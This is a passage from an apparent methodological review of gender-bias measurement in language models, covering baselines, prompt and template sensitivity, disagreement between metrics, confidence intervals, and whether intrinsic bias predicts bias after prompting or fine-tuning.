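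Kurita and colleagues compared their score with a version of the Word Embedding Association Test on five sets of words, three of which concerned gender. The embedding test found no statistically significant association in BERT, while their score found one in every set. Other results cast doubt on the blank sentence as a baseline. After the correction, BERT still associated 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with men. Kurita and colleagues take this as a strong preference for male pronouns. But the prior is meant to remove such a preference, and BERT is unlikely to connect men with so many virtues and so many faults. More likely, the blank sentence, which was "___ is ___" for these traits, makes "she" unusually probable compared with an ordinary sentence, so almost any real word seems to shift the model toward "he".

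A causal model cannot fill two blanks, but researchers can adapt the method. When the pronoun comes first, they can use the model's own probabilities to correct for the pronoun's base rate. In the carpenter example from the discussion of sentence scores, the ratio of P(carpenter | He was a) to P(carpenter | She was a) already leaves out how common each pronoun is as an opening word. The word score that UnStereoEval uses to select words has the same form, so the base rate cancels there too. UnStereoEval leaves the base rate in when it scores models, so its word scores and model scores do not match.

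When the occupation comes first, the researcher can replace it with a neutral word and compare "The plumber said that" with "The person said that". In *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, Henlein and Mehler (2022) adapted the BERT score to GPT-2 and similar models in this way, replacing household objects with a neutral word in unfinished sentences to measure which rooms the models associate with the objects. The method can also be applied to gender, but the result depends on the neutral word. If a model's odds of "he" over "she" are 6 after "plumber", 2 after "person" and 4 after "worker", the bias is ln(6/2) = 1.10 with "person" as the baseline and ln(6/4) = 0.41 with "worker". "Worker" may itself have a male association, and using it as the baseline would remove that association from the score for "plumber". Averaging over several neutral words reduces the influence of any one of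 them.

A prior also does not correct for real differences between men and women. *Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the BERT score to models of clinical notes, where many conditions are more common in one sex. A significant score for such a condition may not mean that the model has an unintended bias, so the study also looked at published disease rates and at the share of men and women among patients with each condition. The prior accounts for how often each gender appears overall, but judging the remaining difference still requires a standard of fairness.

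### Random variation between samples

Probabilities read directly from a model are the same every time, apart from tiny computing differences. Generated text varies from one sample to the next, so a difference between one story about a man and one about a woman may be chance. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, measured this variation and used it as the baseline:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "John is a man working as a doctor" and sample 100 continuations.
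2. Do the same for "Jane is a woman working as a doctor".
3. Use GPT-3.5 to rewrite John's continuations so that they are about Jane.
4. Measure the average difference between a rewritten text and one that was about Jane from the start. This is the bias, B.
5. Measure the average difference between two texts from the same prompt, separately for John (V₁) and Jane (V₂). This is the sampling variation.

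The final score compares the two:

F = B² ÷ (V₁ × V₂)

A score of 1 means that texts from different prompts differ no more than texts from the same prompt. The rewriting in step 3 matters because the group a text mentions can affect its score. In an example from the paper, a standard classifier rated a sentence as more toxic when only the word "white" was changed to "black". If both texts are about Jane, this kind of error affects them equally.

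Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues measured differences in vocabulary (the share of words that two texts do not have in common) and in sentiment (how positive or negative the text is). For the original LLaMA 13B, texts from the John and Jane prompts differed in 87.8% of their words. Two texts from the same prompt differed almost as much, by 86.4% for John and 87.6% for Jane, so the vocabulary score was only 1.02. Without this baseline, the 87.8% would look like a very large bias. The model's sentiment score was 1.01. GPT-2 scored 1.00 for vocabulary and 1.03 for sentiment, and InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, scored 1.04 and 1.09.

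The researchers report that the differences were statistically significant for every model except GPT-2. They were also very small, and GPT-3.5 may have contributed to them. Only John's texts go through GPT-3.5, so any change it makes that is unrelated to gender would still count as bias. The researchers discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original, and GPT-2's score of 1.00 on vocabulary suggests that the remaining effect is slight.

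An average over all words can also hide a stereotype that appears in only a few of them. In the texts from LLaMA and InstructGPT, the phrases more common for John were often about professional ability, money and technology, while those more common for Jane included "husband", "hobbies" and "caring". The researchers chose these phrases because their frequencies differed, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the themes match common stereotypes. A measure limited to such themes would probably detect more bias than one that weights every word equally.

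### When the general preference is itself the bias

Comparison with a control prompt or a prior isolates how much a particular word shifts the model's starting preference. This shows whether a model associates plumbing with men, but it doesn't measure how often the model treats a person as male by default, which also depends on the starting preference.

Suppose one model gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "The person said that", and another has log-odds of −2. In both, changing "person" to "nurse" shifts the log-odds by +1. The control-prompt score is the same, but the pronouns are not:

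| | "He" after "person" | "He" after "nurse" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no general preference | 50% | 27% | +1 |
| Model with a strong preference for "he" | 88% | 73% | +1 |

The second model would refer to most nurses as men, because its ordinary stereotype about nursing is much weaker than its general tendency to leave women out. Subtracting the baseline removes that general tendency from the score entirely.

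All of that tendency should count as bias if fairness means equal shares, but only a departure from the training text should count if fairness means matching that text. There is also a practical reason to measure the tendency. *Llama 2* suggests that a model trained on fewer documents containing "she" may learn less about the contexts in which the word appears, as well as produce it less often.

Researchers can avoid hiding either problem by publishing the control prompt's log-odds next to the shift. UnStereoEval is also useful if its results are read mainly as a measure of the general preference. Mistral 7B prefers "he" in 73% of filtered WinoBias pairs. This is good evidence that the model favors "he" when the sentence gives little reason to, though it is only weak evidence of a hidden stereotype.

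## How far scores depend on wording and choice of metric

Changing the neutral word in a control prompt from "person" to "worker" can halve a bias score. The researcher's choice of test sentences, answer format and scoring formula can matter as much. If an equally reasonable choice would give a very different result, the score depends on the design of the test as much as on the model.

### Prompts that mention gender

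Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked whether models respond differently when a prompt resembles a test of gender bias. Their prompts mention a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache. They recorded how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they", including forms such as "him" and "hers", in four task formats:

- Completion: the model continues a text such as "There is a person with long hair."
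- Association: the model gives the first word that comes to mind for the attribute.
- Multiple choice: the model picks the next word from five options.
- Sentence completion: the model picks one of several ready-made sentences.

Within each format, the prompts vary in whether they mention gender and whether they contain an instruction. The plainest association prompt is "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is". The version that mentions gender replaces "word" with "gendered pronoun". The version with an instruction turns the statement into a question followed by "The word is:". Only the association task has all four combinations, because multiple choice, for example, doesn't work without an instruction.

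To compare two prompts, they calculated each pronoun's share under both:

distance = ½ × the sum over "he", "she" and "they" of |share under prompt 1 − share under prompt 2|

Suppose the shares of "he", "she" and "they" go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of the pronoun probability has moved, all of it from "he" to "they". The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

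The average distance was about 0.5 for most of the six models, but Llama 3.1 8B shifted far less. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. These changes made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the change in "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of the continuations that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the shift to "they" did not simply move gendered wording later in the text.

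Some of the shift may come from other differences between the prompts. In the multiple-choice task, the version that mentions gender offers "They" as an option, while the other version offers "She". Asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for a "word", so a model could reasonably answer the two differently. In the association prompts without an instruction, between 61% and 100% of the generated answers contained no usable pronoun. Gao and Kreiss excluded these answers from their counts, but they describe no similar filter for the probabilities, so some of the pronoun shares may be calculated from very small probabilities.

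Changes in wording shifted the pronouns that models generated more than the probabilities the models assigned to them. For example, if the probability of "he" falls from 55% to 45% and that of "she" rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.1. A model that always writes the more probable pronoun would switch from always writing "he" to always writing "she", a distance of 1. Gao and Kreiss conclude that counting generated pronouns exaggerates bias. But they compared how much wording changed each measure, not how much bias each measure showed.

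They also made small additions to two existing bias tests. In one test, they put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. The bias score fell by at least 70% in all four sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model family, and in one size it went from 0.42 to −0.10.

### Whether base models respond in the same way

Gao and Kreiss state that all six models in the main experiment were instruction-tuned, but they list one as "Meta-Llama-3.1-8B", Meta's name for the base checkpoint (the tuned version's name ends in "Instruct"). That model hardly reacted to mentions of gender. When they repeated the other existing test, the smallest change was again in a model listed under a base name, LLaMA-2-7b.

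If the names are accurate, the shift toward "they" may come mainly from later training. Gao and Kreiss suggest two likely causes. Instruction tuning could teach models to recognize the format of a test and comply with it, and reinforcement learning could reward answers that seem socially desirable. They do not claim that the models know they are being tested. A model, including a base model, could also have learned that text about gender bias contains more neutral pronouns than other text. Only one or two of the models tested may be base models, so the experiment cannot show how base models in general respond to such prompts.

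There is more direct evidence that base models are sensitive to other changes in a prompt. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 models on 2,016 gender questions from BBQ, using nine prompt formats. One format had no instruction. The other eight combined four instructions with either capital or small letters for the answer options. For questions in which the text gives the answer, their bias score is the model's accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the answer contradicts it. The table gives the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across the nine formats:

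| Model | Range without examples | Range with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 12.70 points | 16.67 points |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 28.97 points | 6.35 points |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 34.13 points | 7.54 points |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 14.29 points | 6.75 points |
| Falcon 7B, base | 20.83 points | 13.29 points |
| Falcon 7B, tuned | 18.65 points | 20.63 points |

Neither base nor tuned models were consistently more stable. The ranges are large compared with the scores. With worked examples, base Llama 2 7B had an average score of 12.39 and a range of 16.67. Base Falcon averaged 0.53, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, which is about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its associations.

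BBQ questions are also closer to ordinary prompting than to a next-word test, and these base models date from 2023. The results show that base models can be very sensitive to format, but a test of plain sentences on a newer model could be more stable.

### Small edits to templates

Even without instructions, a slight change to a sentence can move the score. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited templates while keeping their meaning nearly the same. They used RoBERTa, a masked model, and the score that Kurita and colleagues had designed to correct for a pronoun's prior probability. The table gives the share of character traits that the model associated more with men:

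| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[person] is [trait]" (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "[person] was [trait]" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "[person] can be described as [trait]" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing "is" to "was" turned a strong female lean into a strong male one, but the figures for positive and negative traits moved together and were never more than five points apart. The edits therefore changed the model's overall lean toward one gender, probably because the correction for the prior works differently in each template. They hardly changed whether the model associates better traits with men or with women. In this case, the difference between the two figures within a template is much more stable than either figure alone.

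Seshadri and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are positive or negative. Of 40 edited templates, 13 led to a different conclusion about gender bias than the original did. In most of these, a significant difference became non-significant.

Edits can also change which model looks more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) added harmless details to Winogender sentences, such as a clause saying that the client had just returned from the beach. SpanBERT scored as less biased than the smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on the original sentences, but as more biased than it when the clause followed the participant (the client in this example). In a second test, a model has to recognize that "The doctor bought a bagel" does not settle whether a man bought it. Negating the verbs cut one older model's measured bias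 from 41.64 to 13.40.

Selvam and colleagues explain that these tests treat every change of answer as an effect of gender, although it may have other causes. For example, a model may link "she" to the nearest person, and an added clause changes who that is. Their study included no Llama- or Mistral-style causal models, but the explanation applies to any model that does not fully understand the sentences.

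*SPAGBias* (2026) used five versions of a prompt to measure how models associate places with gender. The version affected the results considerably, but all the models still had significant bias. Evidence that a model has an association can therefore be much stronger than evidence about the exact size of that association.

### The form of the answer

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same 360 BBQ questions to tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B as multiple-choice questions, as statements to rate on a scale, and as open questions. Mistral was the most biased of the three models with multiple choice and the least biased with open questions.

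Each format can hide bias in a different way. In open answers, models more often avoided choosing a person. On rating scales, strong answers for and against a stereotype canceled out, so averages for the ambiguous questions were near zero. Even within multiple choice, changing the order of the options sometimes reversed the direction of the bias.

The order of options matters just as much for base models. In *D2.4 Report on Benchmarking and Analysis*, Karanikolopoulos, Papadakos and colleagues used the Themis platform to compare base and tuned models from five families. Each item gives the model a sentence with a blank and two options, labeled A and B, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. The model then gets the same question with the options swapped. The researchers calculated the stereotype score only from items where the model chose the same content both times, and called the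 share of such items coverage.

They read the answers both from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and from generated text. For gender, the two methods usually gave scores within two points of each other. The main exception was base Llama 3.1 8B on CrowS-Pairs, which scored 80% from next-token probabilities, with 53% coverage, and 88% from generated text, with 16% coverage.

Leaving out inconsistent items has a larger effect. A model that answers "A" in both orders picks the stereotype once and the anti-stereotype once, so these items would contribute exactly 50% if they counted. The score over both orders is therefore:

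coverage × score on consistent items + (1 − coverage) × 50%

The last column applies this formula to the published next-token results for the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs:

| Model | Coverage | Score, consistent pairs | Score, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 10B, base | 45% | 75% | 61% |
| Falcon3 10B, tuned | 61% | 73% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 56% | 82% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | 56% | 78% | 66% |
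| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 31% | 82% | 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 52% | 81% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 7B, tuned | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 45% | 87% | 67% |
| Qwen3 30B, tuned | 44% | 80% | 63% |

Every model leans toward stereotypes under both rules, but the apparent effect of tuning depends on the rule. Tuned Falcon is slightly less biased than base Falcon on consistent pairs and slightly more biased over both orders, while the reverse is true for Llama. Both rules are valid. The first counts only pairs where a model's preference between the options outweighs its preference for a letter, while the score over both orders also reflects how often this happens.

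Karanikolopoulos and colleagues warn against trusting scores with low coverage. Base Llama 3 8B is an extreme case, with a gender score of 89% that comes from only 4% of the pairs. They also found that scores vary with the type of item. On StereoSet, the five base models in the table scored 83% to 93% for gender on single sentences, but 68% to 77% when they had to choose a follow-up sentence.

### Agreement between metrics

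If two metrics measure the same bias, they should rank models or occupations in a similar order. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) tested this on BERT and similar masked models. The researchers drew 20 random sets of ten occupations for each gender and checked whether different versions of an embedding test agreed on which sets were more biased. The correlations were often weak, even for templates with almost no content, and scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slightly negative correlation. Results were more consistent when the researchers used the word's own vector instead of one for the whole sentence.

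They also compared complete metrics across five models and again found poor agreement. But five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because with that number a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Later research found similar disagreement among prompt-based metrics. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) report an average correlation of only 0.3 between metrics for gender. They raised the correlation to 0.90 by using other language models to write additional prompts and selecting the combination that gave the highest correlation. Part of that increase is automatic, because they chose the prompts that made the metrics agree.

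More prompts should improve agreement between metrics for a legitimate reason too. Random variation in two scores weakens the correlation between them. If half the variation in each score came from the choice of prompts, two measures of exactly the same bias would correlate at only about 0.5. A low correlation can therefore mean that the metrics measure different things or that each uses too few prompts.

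Noise is unlikely to fully explain why bias benchmarks rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Bias benchmarks with the same design ranked models similarly even when they covered different groups of people, while benchmarks about the same group often disagreed if their designs differed. A model's rank on a gender benchmark may therefore depend more on how it handles that type of question than on its gender bias. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods rank models differently.

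A benchmark usually combines a dataset with a formula, and Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that researchers should treat these as separate choices. One of their measures of bias in a RoBERTa model trained to predict occupations from biographies was the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in the model's precision for women and men. With the same model and formula, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.80 after they repeated some biographies to balance the genders within each occupation.

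### Sampling error

Suppose a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in 140 of 250 pairs, a stereotype score of 56%. The standard error and the 95% interval are:

standard error = √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.14 percentage points

95% interval = 56 ± 1.96 × 3.14 ≈ 49.8% to 62.2%

The interval includes 50%, so this result is compatible with no preference for stereotypes. The uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences, because the 250 pairs are a small sample of all possible pairs. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 1,050 pairs.

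This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true of templates. If 25 pairs share a template that favors "he", they may all lean the same way. A standard correction reduces the number of pairs to an effective number:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten templates of 25 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1, the 250 pairs provide about as much information as 74 independent ones, so the interval widens to roughly 45% to 67%.

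Researchers can also estimate the interval by bootstrapping. They draw templates and occupations at random from their own lists, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score, a thousand times or more. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these scores. Merzlyakova and colleagues resampled questions in this way. The method needs a reasonable number of templates, and with only one it can't show how wording affects the score.

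Comparisons between models can be more precise than their separate intervals would imply, because both models are scored on the same pairs. Suppose a second model scores 60% on the 250 pairs. If the results were independent, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of 8.6 points. But if the models disagree on only 30 pairs, with 20 adding to one model's score and 10 to the other's, the margin is about 4.3 points, half as large. The difference is still not quite significant.

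None of these intervals includes variation from training, such as the spread among the ten versions of Pythia with different random seeds.

### What to report with a score

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret a bias score or repeat the test:

- The exact checkpoint, including whether it is a base or a tuned model. A family name and a size are not enough, as the uncertainty about Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Gao and Kreiss illustrates.
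- All the templates, with the score for each one or at least the range. An average over many templates is more reliable, but it can hide a reversal between two of them.
- An interval that accounts for the choice of both templates and items.
- The total probability of the words or answers being compared. For the tuned Llama 2 13B in the Themis study, neither "A" nor "B" was ever the most probable next token on CrowS-Pairs. The calculation still produced a stereotype score of 38.7%, which looks like a preference for anti-stereotypes.
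- The scoring rule. This includes which word forms count, whether the score sums or averages over tokens, and what happens to inconsistent or unusable answers.

All of this can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We tested Mistral-7B-v0.3 (base) on 40 occupations in each of 50 templates. The log-odds of 'she' over 'he', including capitalized forms, averaged −0.9 (95% interval −1.3 to −0.5, resampling templates and occupations). Template averages ranged from −2.0 to +0.3. The pronouns together had 38% of the next-token probability on average."

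## Whether intrinsic bias predicts bias in use

Whether intrinsic scores can warn of unequal treatment depends on whether the social biases a model learns in pre-training lead to harmful behavior after someone adapts the model to a task. The bias transfer hypothesis, named in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), is that they do. People adapt models by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, or by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

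### Early studies of fine-tuning

Most early studies found little connection between intrinsic bias and bias in use. In 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared scores on the Word Embedding Association Test with bias in systems for coreference resolution and hate speech detection, and found no correlation. *Bias in Language Models* notes that they used fixed word embeddings, not the context-dependent vectors of later models. In 2022 Cao and colleagues tested 19 models, mainly versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found only weak correlations after fine-tuning.

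Steed and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion. They found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model may not improve its behavior after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. But pre-training still mattered, since simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective when the model had already been pre-trained.

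Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found more evidence of transfer in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They first trained a model to be less biased, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further bias reduction. They tested this on tasks that included coreference resolution and predicting occupations from short biographies, and concluded that the initial bias reduction can make the final model less biased.

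One objection to the negative findings is that researchers measured different things before and after adaptation. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that Cao and colleagues measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities of StereoSet sentences, but measured bias after adaptation by running a stereotype classifier on generated text. A low correlation could mean that bias did not transfer, or that the two scores measured different kinds of bias. Delobelle and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results to incompatible metrics.

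Fine-tuning also changes the weights and adds whatever bias the new data contains. Even a reliable finding that bias does not survive fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence about prompting.

### One measure for plain text and prompts

Mackraz and colleagues, followed by Sivakumar and colleagues, avoided the metric problem by measuring selection bias in both conditions. Selection bias is the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. The researchers gave Llama, Falcon and Mistral models the WinoBias sentences as plain text and as multiple-choice questions whose options, including "Unknown", were in random order. The zero-shot prompts contained only the question, and the few-shot prompts included three worked examples before it.

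This gave them two selection biases for each of 40 occupations, one from plain text and one from prompting. They calculated the correlation between the two across occupations, repeating the prompted tests with five random seeds:

| Model | Average bias, plain text | Average bias, zero-shot | Average bias, few-shot | Correlation with plain text, zero-shot | Correlation with plain text, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
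| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 36.87% | 27.79% | 25.72% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 21.96% | 9.88% | 11.18% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 29.46% | 28.23% | 27.07% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 30.93% | 23.81% | 26.22% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, tuned | 34.06% | unreliable | 29.15% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 40.87% | 29.09% | 23.48% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Every correlation is at least 0.94, including those for the two base models. Instruction tuning also barely changes the pattern across occupations, so an occupation that leans male in a base model's plain-text predictions will very probably lean male in the tuned model's answers to these questions.

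The table omits one published figure because it appears to be a copying error. In the main results of both papers, the zero-shot row for tuned Mistral matches the Llama 3 8B row in every column. An appendix to the 2024 paper gives Mistral different accuracies, 99.12% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 86.36% on anti-stereotypical ones, but repeats Llama's bias figures. On unambiguous sentences, selection bias should be close to the gap between those accuracies, 12.76 points. The published figure is 7.30%, so it is probably wrong, and the average of 27.79% that depends on it is unreliable.

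### The pattern of bias and its size

These correlations are strong evidence that prompting preserves the pattern of bias on WinoBias, but the test is easy to pass because both conditions use the same sentences, the same occupations and the same choice between two people. A hiring tool or a story generator would differ from the plain-text test in all three respects.

The choice of occupations also helps to produce a high correlation. WinoBias has 20 male-dominated and 20 female-dominated jobs, and the models nearly always lean in the expected direction. Suppose that in both conditions the male-dominated jobs average +35% and the female-dominated jobs −35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. Suppose also that within each group, a job's bias in one condition is unrelated to its bias in the other. The correlation across all 40 jobs would still be:

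35² ÷ (35² + 10²) = 1,225 ÷ 1,325 ≈ 0.92

A correlation of 0.94 may therefore mostly reflect that a model sorts jobs into the same two groups both times. Calculating the correlation separately within each group of 20 jobs would be a stricter test.

The correlation of 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance. The 200 data points cover the same 40 occupations across five seeds, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent points would. But even with only 40 independent points, the 95% interval would be about 0.89 to 0.97.

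A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If prompting halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B comes close to this, since its average bias fell from 21.96% on plain text to 9.88% with prompting, while the correlation was 0.94. Its plain-text score would therefore have overestimated its prompted bias by a factor of more than two.

The plain-text scores also did not reliably predict which model would be less biased when prompted. Base Mistral had the highest plain-text bias of the six models but the second-lowest few-shot bias. Tuned Falcon had a slightly lower plain-text score than base Falcon but a higher score under both kinds of prompt.

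Part of the fall in average bias comes from better comprehension. Prompting made Llama 3 8B more accurate on unambiguous sentences, and its bias on them fell from 27.73% to 7.30%. Its bias on ambiguous sentences rose slightly, from 46.01% to 48.69%, even though it could now answer "Unknown". Tuned Falcon showed the same pattern, and its bias on ambiguous sentences rose from 39.73% to 45.41%. For these two models, the lower average is not evidence that prompting weakened the stereotypes.

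Sivakumar and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causation. They offer one clue to a mechanism: the attention heads of Mistral 7B behaved almost identically in the two conditions. A stronger test would be to change the heads that contribute most to plain-text bias and see whether prompted bias also falls. They altered those heads but report the effect only for plain text.

### Worked examples and debiasing prompts

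The same researchers tried to eliminate the correlation between plain-text and prompted bias by changing the prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 worked examples and varied whether the answers matched stereotypes. With 100 examples spread evenly over the occupations, average bias was 30.64% when the answers were stereotypical and 20.55% when they were anti-stereotypical. Average bias was lowest, at 15.13%, with 100 anti-stereotypical examples concentrated on the model's most biased occupations. This prompt often reversed the direction of an occupation's bias on unambiguous sentences, but the overall correlation between prompted and plain-text bias was at least 0.90 in all of these experiments.

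Direct instructions had a similar effect. When Mackraz and colleagues told tuned Falcon to choose the option that "embraces misogyny and gender bias", its average bias rose from 28.23% to 39.50%, and the correlation was 0.98. Instructions to be fair were less effective. With the best one they found for Llama 3 70B, an instruction to pay attention only to grammar, zero-shot bias rose slightly, from 9.88% to 11.81%.

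Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step also left the correlation at 0.98. Sivakumar and colleagues write that this reduced overall bias compared with other prompts, but in their figures it rose from 27.79% with the ordinary zero-shot prompt to 34.41%.

They then tested debiasing methods that other researchers had proposed. Several barely changed the results. For example, one method has the model answer and then asks it to remove bias from its answer. With this method, the average bias of Llama 3 8B was 29.59% and the correlation 0.97. Two approaches had larger effects:

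- Causality-based debiasing first presents the question with neutral placeholders, then asks it again with the original words, so that the model relies on the facts in the sentence.
- Anti-stereotyping adds a false generalization that contradicts the stereotype, on the pattern of "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women".

The table gives the average bias for tuned models, with its correlation to plain-text bias in brackets:

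| Model | Ordinary zero-shot prompt | Causality-based debiasing | Anti-stereotyping ("all") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79% (0.98) | 5.67% (0.69) | 18.05% (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88% (0.94) | 5.98% (0.88) | 28.96% (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23% (0.97) | 17.98% (0.93) | 15.48% (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | unreliable (0.98) | 16.39% (0.95) | 15.88% (−0.56) |

Causality-based debiasing greatly reduced bias in Llama 3 8B and weakened the correlation between intrinsic bias and bias in use. Some of the weakening may be due to chance, because small biases are harder to distinguish from random variation. In Falcon, bias fell by more than a third while the correlation barely changed, so a high correlation does not mean that a debiasing method has failed.

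A negative correlation also does not mean that debiasing has succeeded. In Llama 3 70B, anti-stereotyping almost tripled the average bias and reversed its direction, so that the model favored men for jobs it had associated with women, and women for jobs it had associated with men. Replacing "all" with "most" worked better for Llama 3 8B, reducing average bias to 9.33%. Neutral statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect on that model, so the content of the false generalization mattered, not just the added sentence.

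Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts, but the evidence is weak. It comes from four models, and the model with the strongest reasoning, Llama 3 70B, kept a higher correlation under causality-based debiasing than the smaller Llama did. Their broader conclusion, that no prompt worked consistently across models, has better support.

### Short tests and longer writing

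People often use language models to write, and a short test of bias may not predict what the models write. In *Bias in Language Models* (the 2025 version), Lum, Anthis and colleagues compared short tests with longer writing tests on nine models, including versions of Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4. They call the longer tests RUTEd (pronounced "rooted"), for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

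Their short test is the next-word test with the context "{occupation} is". The longer tests ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of a fictional product user with that job, and a paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers generated many texts for each of the 40 WinoBias occupations and used pronouns to decide whether each was about a man or a woman. They then calculated three scores for every test:

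- Neutrality is the average difference between the male and female shares, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Skew is the same average with the signs kept, so it measures an overall lean toward men or women.
- Stereotype is the average share of the stereotypical gender minus the share of the other gender.

Scores on the short test did not correlate significantly with scores on the longer ones. The model with the least bias on the short test was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to have the least bias on the longer tests. Scores on one longer test also mostly did not predict scores on another, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still produce unbalanced user profiles.

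For example, an earlier version of the study tested seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased of the three on all three short tests, one of which used WinoBias. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased of the three on only two of nine scores (three scores for each of three tasks). A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased on three of the nine, on average.

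Short tests may still have predictive value despite these results. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The short test used here is also a weak example, since its gendered words rarely fit the context. A better-designed test might do better, but no single score could predict all three writing tasks well if the tasks give conflicting results.

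The results also do not contradict the high correlations for WinoBias, because the two studies make different comparisons. Sivakumar and colleagues compare occupations within one model and find that a model that links carpenters with men in plain text also does so when prompted. Lum and colleagues compare models with one another, which is the evidence a developer needs to choose between them, and find that a model with a lower short-test score does not reliably write with less bias. Both findings can be true, as the change in base Mistral's rank under few-shot prompting shows.

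### Fairness to the people who use a model

So far, "bias" has meant how a model treats the men and women in a text. A model can also work better for some users than for others. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that these are separate problems. They define association bias as differences in how a model represents words for different groups, and empirical fairness as equal performance for users from those groups.

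They support this with a thought experiment about a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. A population has four groups, from the north, south, east and west. Southerners use the word "northern" in complaints, so the program learns that it is a negative word, which is an association bias against northerners. Removing the association makes the program worse at recognizing southerners' complaints and doesn't help northerners, who never use the word. Reducing a bias against a group helps that group's members only if they use the affected words more than other people, or differently.

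Cabello and colleagues cite research suggesting that intrinsic bias often does not predict bias in use. In one study, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Correcting a model's associations with those names would mainly affect how well it handles posts by young women.

They also compared three measures of association bias with two measures of fairness in 13 masked models. For the fairness measures, a model filled gaps in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". They checked whether its predictions matched men's answers better than women's.

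They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only whether each correlation is positive or negative. Correlations calculated from their published scores, ignoring the direction of each bias, are between −0.15 and 0.19 in five of the six comparisons. The sixth is 0.61, between one embedding measure and the gap in how highly the models ranked men's and women's answers. With 13 models, a correlation above about 0.55 is statistically significant, although a single significant result among six comparisons could be due to chance. The data therefore fit a weak or inconsistent relationship better than independence.

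This finding is compatible with the evidence that intrinsic bias transfers when models are prompted, because a hiring tool could process instructions from men and women equally well and still rate female applicants lower.

### Reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning

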